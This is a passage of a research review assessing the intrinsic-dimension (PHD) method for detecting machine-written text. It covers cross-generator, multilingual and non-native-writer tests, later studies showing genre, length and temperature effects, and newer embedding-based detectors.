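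Some of this stability follows from the design. A fine-tuned RoBERTa can learn thousands of patterns peculiar to one collection, while training a detector with a single input can do little more than move the cut-off. The cut-off could still have been wrong for a new subject, but it wasn't, and this result is the best support for the claim of robustness, at least for these three sources and one generator. PHD was less accurate on familiar text, where it was right about 80% of the time and RoBERTa was almost perfect.

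The test across generators supports the claim much less well. All the text was Wikipedia-style, and the team trained the detector on one generator's output and tested it on another's.

| Trained on | Tested on | RoBERTa accuracy (%) | PHD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OPT | 99.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-3.5 | 93.3 | 83.2 |
| OPT | GPT-2 | 98.8 | 76.9 |
| OPT | GPT-3.5 | 96.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-2 | 93.7 | 75.9 |
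| GPT-3.5 | OPT | 98.2 | 75.7 |

RoBERTa was more accurate in every comparison, by at least ten percentage points. Tulchinskii and colleagues acknowledge that it did better on average, but argue that PHD should be more robust to entirely new models because its accuracy changed less with the training generator. The results don't support this, because RoBERTa lost at most six points when the generator changed and was still well ahead. A future generator might reduce RoBERTa's accuracy much further, but nothing in this experiment indicates that PHD would then do better. PHD's clear advantage was on texts about new subjects.

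### Ten languages

For other languages the team used XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. They gave ChatGPT the heading and first sentence of a Wikipedia page, asked it to continue, and compared its output with human-written Wikipedia text. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

| Language | PHD | MLE |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.709 | 0.650 |
| English | 0.781 | 0.770 |
| French | 0.790 | 0.804 |
| German | 0.767 | 0.788 |
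| Italian | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Japanese | 0.737 | 0.753 |
| Polish | 0.794 | 0.850 |
| Russian | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Spanish | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian | 0.768 | 0.821 |

Both estimators did better than guessing in every language, and MLE was the better of the two in eight of the ten. Detection worked best in Italian and Spanish, where human text has the highest dimension (about 10), and worst in Chinese and Japanese, where it has the lowest (about 7). The team noticed this pattern but did not explain it.

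No single cut-off works for all ten languages, because their average dimensions differ. Human-written Chinese averages about 7, which is lower than machine-written English, so a cut-off chosen for English would wrongly flag much human-written Chinese as machine-generated. The team did not compare the method with other detectors in this test. All ten languages have plenty of text for training language models, and the team said they did not know how the method would perform in languages with less.

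### Essays by non-native writers

False accusations are a particular danger for people writing in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the 88 American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector, according to figures in Liang (2025), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had unusually predictable wording, which many detectors treat as a sign of machine authorship.

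Tulchinskii and colleagues ran their detector on the same essays. PHD wrongly flagged 26% of the TOEFL essays, compared with 58% for OpenAI's classifier and 52% for GPTZero. All three wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the American essays. MLE wrongly flagged more of the TOEFL essays than PHD did, but fewer than OpenAI's classifier or GPTZero.

The team chose the cut-off on unrelated data, the introductions of Wikipedia articles and GPT-3.5's versions of them. They set it where the false positive and false negative rates were equal, at 26.8% for PHD. They also report that PHD and MLE caught far more ChatGPT-written essays than the two rivals did, even when the prompt asked for simpler or more complex words. The lower false positive rate was therefore not simply the result of flagging fewer texts.

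Halving the rate of false accusations is an improvement, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that accuracy is stable across levels of proficiency. PHD still flagged non-native writers more than 26 times as often as native ones. With the same cut-off, the false positive rate was below 1% for the American essays and about 27% for the Wikipedia introductions, a large variation for a property that is supposed to be nearly constant in human writing. The groups of essay writers also differed in age and assignment, as well as proficiency.

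The team also asked GPT-4 to improve the TOEFL essays. PHD then flagged only 7.7% of them and GPTZero flagged 19%, while the rate for OpenAI's classifier fell by a factor of 15, to about 4%. The team presents the lower rates as a further reduction in bias, but they could equally be a weakness, because the detectors flagged fewer essays after a language model had rewritten them.

### Short texts, lists and high temperature

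The estimate needs a fairly long passage. The team aimed for about 300 tokens and excluded texts with fewer than 50. In a text of 60 tokens, the subsets range only from 40 to 60 points, and over that range the trees for dimensions 9 and 7.5 differ in growth by less than 1%. Short length may explain the paper's most extreme errors on machine-written text, which were two GPT-3.5 passages of about 50 words each. One, about a military raid, had an estimated dimension of 31.1, and the other, about rainfall at the Maya city of Tikal, had 20.9. One of the human-written texts that the detector got most badly wrong was part of a Wikipedia article that lists historic districts and the streets around them. Such lists repeat the same few patterns, which can easily lower their estimated dimension and cause the detector to classify them as machine-written.

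Tulchinskii and colleagues also acknowledge randomness as a limitation. Texts from one generator vary widely in dimension. The random subsets add more noise, so the same passage can get a different score on a second run. More repetitions would reduce this noise but slow the method down.

They also warn that the detector works only on fluent text generated at a fairly low temperature, a setting that controls how often a generator picks unlikely words. At high temperatures, or with poor generators, machine-written text has a higher average dimension than human text, so a detector that flags low dimensions would classify it as human. The team say the detector would need recalibrating for such text. Recalibration may not be enough, though. If the dimension rises smoothly with temperature, machine-written and human-written texts have the same average dimension at some intermediate temperature,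 and a cut-off on dimension would be of little use there.

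## Later tests of the intrinsic-dimension detector and the methods that followed

The 2023 detector relies on the assumption that human writing has nearly the same intrinsic dimension whatever its subject. Several of its developers have since published evidence against this assumption.

### Genre and vocabulary

Pedashenko and colleagues, who presented their paper at EACL in March 2026, measured PHD over a much wider range of writing than the three sources used in 2023. Their texts came from the development set of the GenAI Content Detection Task, which mixes human writing with the output of many language models. They kept 172,750 of its 261,758 texts, excluding any that were shorter than 150 tokens, had unstable estimates, or had a dimension outside the range 2 to 18.

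| Kind of text | Examples | Mean PHD |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technical | PubMed, arXiv | 7.5 to 8 |
| News and encyclopedic | CNN, Wikipedia | 8 to 9 |
| Opinion, forums and fiction | Reddit debates, short stories | 9 to 10.5 |

This contradicts the 2023 paper, as the team acknowledge, and it is a serious problem for a detector with a single threshold. The gap between human and machine text in 2023 was about 1.5, while the genres differ by up to twice that. If machine-written fiction also falls 1.5 below human fiction, it would average about 9, well above the average for scientific papers. A single threshold would then either miss most machine-written stories or wrongly flag most human-written scientific papers. Separate thresholds for each genre would help, but setting them requires examples from each genre, which the 2023 method was meant to make unnecessary.

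The values in the table come from the embeddings of Google's Gemma-2-2B, whereas the 2023 detector used RoBERTa. In one of the team's experiments, the median PHD was 8.7 with Gemma, 8.1 with Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 9.1 with RoBERTa, so values from different models aren't interchangeable. But the order of the genres was nearly the same with all three, so changing the model doesn't remove the problem.

It is less clear why the 2023 team found a slightly lower dimension for Reddit stories than for Wikipedia, when fiction now ranks highest. In *Short-PHD*, Wei, Mao and colleagues (2025) remeasured the 2023 texts with Llama-3-8B instead of RoBERTa and found the same order, with 10.7 for Wikipedia and 10.2 for the stories. The cause is therefore probably in the texts rather than the model. Length is one possible cause, since the human-written stories averaged only 153 tokens and the Wikipedia articles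 461.

Vocabulary explains much of the variation in PHD between texts. Pedashenko and colleagues measured lexical diversity as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, averaged over a sliding window. Its correlation with PHD was 0.47 for Gemma and 0.71 for RoBERTa, so it accounts for about half the variance in the RoBERTa dimension. Overlap in content words between neighbouring sentences correlated negatively with PHD (−0.40 for Gemma and −0.60 for RoBERTa), and syntax had little influence.

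Repeated words probably lower the estimated dimension by slowing the growth of the spanning tree. Two occurrences of the same word tend to have similar embeddings, so a short link can join them. A larger sample of tokens contains more of these repeats, so the tree lengthens more slowly than it would without them. The team found that tokens are closer to their nearest neighbour when that neighbour is the same token, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, scientific prose would have a low dimension because it repeats its technical terms.

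Differences in vocabulary also undermine the claim that the detector is stable across proficiency levels. The team measured 189 texts, each in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. The mean PHD rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions, which had less varied vocabulary and more repetition, to 12.5 for the advanced ones. Limited vocabulary could be one reason the 2023 detector wrongly flagged a quarter of the TOEFL essays.

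### Hindi

In *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)*, Kavathekar, Rani and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Hindi news. They collected 7,043 articles from the BBC and the Indian broadcaster NDTV, then had five language models write articles from the headlines. The human-written articles had an average PHD of 6.97 for the BBC and 6.78 for NDTV. As with Chinese in 2023, these averages are too low for a cut-off chosen for English.

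A cut-off chosen for Hindi would not work either, because GPT-4's articles averaged 7.00 on the BBC headlines and 6.90 on the NDTV ones, slightly higher than the human articles. GPT-3.5 was just as close to human text, although the 2023 team had found a clear gap for it in English. Google's Bard and two Gemma models averaged between 3.0 and 3.7, which makes them easy to separate from human writing. One summary in the paper contradicts these measurements by listing Bard among the models with human-like dimensions. Pedashenko and colleagues found extremely low dimensions in text that repeats itself, so repetition may have caused the low averages for Bard and Gemma.

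J-Guard, a trained classifier that uses features of journalistic style, could still detect the GPT-4 articles. It correctly labelled 98% to 99% of articles when trained on the same news source. The human and machine articles therefore differed in ways that their average dimension did not reflect.

### Short passages

Wei and colleagues traced the detector's poor performance on short texts to what they call local density peaks. If a random subset contains tokens that are unusually close together or far apart, its tree length moves off the fitted line and changes the slope. Repeated sampling averages out these distortions in a long text, but in a text of 50 tokens the subsets overlap so much that the same distortion keeps recurring.

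Short-PHD remedies this by putting an unrelated passage in front of the text to make it longer. It uses twelve short passages of advice on recognising machine-written text, computes the PHD of each passage and the test text together, and averages the twelve results. Llama computes each token's embedding only from that token and the ones before it, so an inserted passage contributes the same points whatever text follows.

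The method works if the insertion reduces random variation more than it reduces the gap between human and machine text, as it did on the 2023 data. For Reddit stories, the standard deviation of the human texts fell from 1.49 to 0.79. The gap narrowed from 1.33 to 1.03, although Wei and colleagues had assumed it would stay the same.

They then cut how-to articles and Reddit answers to 50 tokens. For text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the average ROC-AUC was 0.65 with plain PHD and 0.83 with Short-PHD. For three older models, it was 0.63 and 0.79. Short-PHD scored about 0.75 with a single inserted passage, so some of its improvement comes from averaging over several. Its advantage over plain PHD was smaller at 100 and 150 tokens.

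Wei and colleagues also ran plain PHD on the full-length 2023 texts, which was effectively an independent replication with a different embedding model. The ROC-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.85, which confirms that the signal exists in that data. Length alone can't explain the difference in dimension between human and generated text. Human text had the higher dimension both on Wikipedia, where human-written articles were longer than GPT-3.5's versions, and on Reddit, where human-written stories were shorter.

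At a false positive rate of 5%, plain PHD detected 55% of GPT-3.5's Wikipedia texts but only 9% of its stories, even though the ROC-AUC for the stories was 0.81. The human-written stories were short, which made the estimates noisy and gave some of them very low estimated dimensions. Keeping false positives to 5% therefore required a cut-off below the estimates for nearly all the machine-written stories. Short-PHD raised the detection rate for stories to 33%.

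### Newer generators and independent benchmarks

Pedashenko and colleagues write that the gap between human and machine text shrinks for newer models, citing *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2024). That paper's introduction describes PHD as robust to new subjects and paraphrasing but calls its overall detection quality "relatively modest". This assessment covers the method as a whole and includes no figures for particular generators.

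Figures from other work do not show PHD's performance declining steadily with newer generators. In 2023 PHD caught more text from GPT-3.5 than from the older GPT-2. In the 50-token tests by Wei and colleagues, its ROC-AUC was 0.66 for GPT-3.5 on both kinds of text, and 0.63 and 0.66 for GPT-4o. The Hindi study found no useful gap for either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-4o, from 2024, is the newest generator with its own PHD score in these studies, and it is far weaker than current models.

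In the broadest independent comparison, the detector did badly on both older and newer generators. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, ran it on 16 collections from four benchmarks, each with 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts. The table gives the range of ROC-AUC over the four collections in each benchmark. Binoculars is a detector that compares how two related language models predict a passage.

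| Benchmark | What the four collections cover | Intrinsic dimension | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | arXiv, Reddit, Yelp, news | 0.56–0.77 | 0.87–0.97 |
| MultiSocial | English, German, Russian, Chinese | 0.49–0.58 | 0.71–0.81 |
| RAID | Cohere, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral | 0.48–0.54 | 0.90–0.95 |
| TSM | four writing tasks, such as summarising | 0.47–0.59 | 0.49–0.63 |

Intrinsic dimension scored below 0.6 in 13 of the 16 collections and averaged 0.57, with a best result of 0.77 on news. With 500 test texts, random guessing would often score between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the four RAID results can't be distinguished from guessing. Intrinsic dimension scored 0.48 on GPT-4 text, compared with 0.90 for Binoculars. Both detectors did poorly on TSM, so the low scores there are little evidence of a weakness specific to intrinsic dimension.

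The benchmarks are harder for this method than the 2023 data. MultiSocial consists of social-media posts, many of which are probably too short for a stable estimate. RAID includes text generated with several sampling methods and text altered by deliberate attacks, such as replacing letters with look-alike characters. When Pedashenko and colleagues replaced one letter in five this way, the median RoBERTa dimension fell from 9.1 to 7.9, roughly the 2023 average for machine text, while the Gemma dimension rose from 8.7 to 9.5. The same replacements could therefore make human text look machine-written to the RoBERTa version of the detector and help machine text evade the Gemma version.

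Sampling temperature also has a large effect on PHD. The same team generated 10,000 texts with each of two versions of Qwen3-8B, at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. With the base version, PHD rose steeply up to a temperature of 0.8 and then levelled off, while with the version trained to follow instructions it rose slowly and almost linearly. Adjusting the cut-off for temperature would be difficult, because someone checking a text usually doesn't know the temperature at which it was generated.

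Quaremba and colleagues nevertheless confirmed the basic observation behind the detector. Using the TwoNN estimator on Llama's representations of Wikipedia articles, they found a lower intrinsic dimension for machine text than for human text.

### Finding where machine text begins

The group's first follow-up still used topology, but to find the first machine-written sentence in a passage. In their boundary paper, Kushnareva and colleagues used ten-sentence passages from a dataset called RoFT (Real or Fake Text), in which a person wrote the opening and a language model usually wrote the rest. They took 8,943 passages from the original dataset, where the machine-written text came mostly from GPT-2 and other early models, and added 6,940 in which GPT-3.5 continued the same openings.

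The team slid a 100-token window along each passage, one token at a time, and computed the PHD at each step. A classifier then compared the shape of the resulting series of dimensions with examples whose boundary is known. The team chose 100 tokens because it was the smallest window that gave stable PHD values. A second version used 20-token windows and TLE, an estimator designed for very small sets of points.

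| Method (exact boundary found, %) | Original RoFT | GPT-3.5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| Sentence lengths only | 14.6 | 25.7 |
| PHD, 100-token window | 23.5 | 17.3 |
| TLE, 20-token window | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| Predictability of each sentence to the model Phi-1.5 | 29.7 | 50.8 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 49.6 | 54.6 |

On the original data, PHD was about as accurate as the people who played RoFT as a game (22.6%), although the players saw the sentences one at a time, which is harder. On GPT-3.5 text, both topological methods did worse than a classifier given only sentence lengths. Window size is a likely reason. A window of 100 tokens covers several sentences, so near the boundary it mixes human and machine text and blurs the change, while a window of 20 gives a very noisy estimate. Kushnareva and colleagues found the predictability scores more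 robust to new subjects than fine-tuned RoBERTa, but did not claim this for the topological methods.

### Detectors without topology

The group's next two detectors kept the language model's embeddings but dropped the topology. In 2024 Kuznetsov and colleagues returned to the trained classifiers that the intrinsic-dimension detector was supposed to improve on. They averaged the token embeddings of each text and trained a logistic regression on these averages. Their main data covered five kinds of writing and five generators. Before any correction, average accuracy ranged from 55% to 85% across unfamiliar kinds of writing and from 68% to 87% across unfamiliar generators.

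Their idea was that part of each embedding carries information about subject and style that misleads the classifier, so removing it should help. They tried three main ways to do this:

- **Coordinates.** They trained on one kind of writing, tested on another, and checked how accuracy changed as they removed each of the embedding's coordinates. After repeating this in the opposite direction, they kept the coordinates that ranked best.
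- **Attention heads.** They set the output of all the heads in one layer of the model to zero.
- **Linguistic properties.** They found the directions in the embedding space that reveal a property such as sentence length or the depth of the syntax tree, and subtracted them. If *P* projects an embedding *z* onto those directions, the classifier receives *z* − *P*(*z*), from which no linear classifier can recover the property better than a constant guess.

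Removing heads or coordinates raised the average score on unfamiliar text by up to 9% with RoBERTa and up to 14% with BERT. These are the best results from particular setups, so typical gains are smaller. The coordinate search needs labelled examples from at least two kinds of writing. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in the data, made no significant difference.

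The second detector was designed mainly to explain how machine text differs from human text. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here *x* is the embedding, *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a learned direction, and most of the strengths *f* are zero. A direction often corresponds to something a person can recognise. The team took these features from Gemma-2-2B, added up each feature's strength over all the tokens of a text, and trained a classifier on the totals. The features worked better than averaged embeddings on familiar data and on separate test sets. With features from layer 16, the classifier also beat the best previous system on that dataset.

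The team interpreted features by reading the texts in which they were strongest and by amplifying them while Gemma was writing. The most widely useful features corresponded to excessive complexity, assertive claims, wordy introductions, repetition and formality. The repetition feature alone identified text from GPT-3.5 and later GPT models almost perfectly. But the two most general features did worse than guessing on text from some older models, and student essays and Yelp reviews were the hardest to classify. The team concluded that detection is easy when people use default prompts but difficult when they ask for a more personal style.

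Pedashenko and colleagues later used the same kind of feature to study PHD itself. Features of formal, academic writing correlated with a lower dimension, and features of personal, emotional or narrative writing with a higher one. The strongest correlations were about 0.4 in magnitude. They describe these effects as causal because strengthening a feature changed the style of Gemma's output in the expected direction. But their published examples don't give the dimension before and after the change, so they are weaker evidence about what causes a high or low dimension.

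Tatiana Gaintseva, who worked on the boundary paper, has also moved to a method without topology. In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) average a text's embeddings in each layer of a language model and score each average by how far it points along a learned direction from human towards machine text. A logistic regression combines the scores from all the layers. When they trained it on one of DetectRL's four kinds of writing and tested it on another, its ROC-AUC was at least 0.82 with GPT-Neo and at least 0.94 with the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Quaremba and colleagues independently developed a similar detector, which needed fewer than 100 labelled texts to come close to its best performance.

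One possible reason these methods outperform PHD is that they measure where in the embedding space a text lies. PHD cannot capture this because it is calculated from a spanning tree, which depends only on the distances between a text's tokens, so shifting or rotating the whole cloud of tokens leaves PHD unchanged. The newer detectors need labelled human and machine texts to learn the direction, and Vishnyakov and Gaintseva expect that theirs may need periodic recalibration as generators and human writing styles change.
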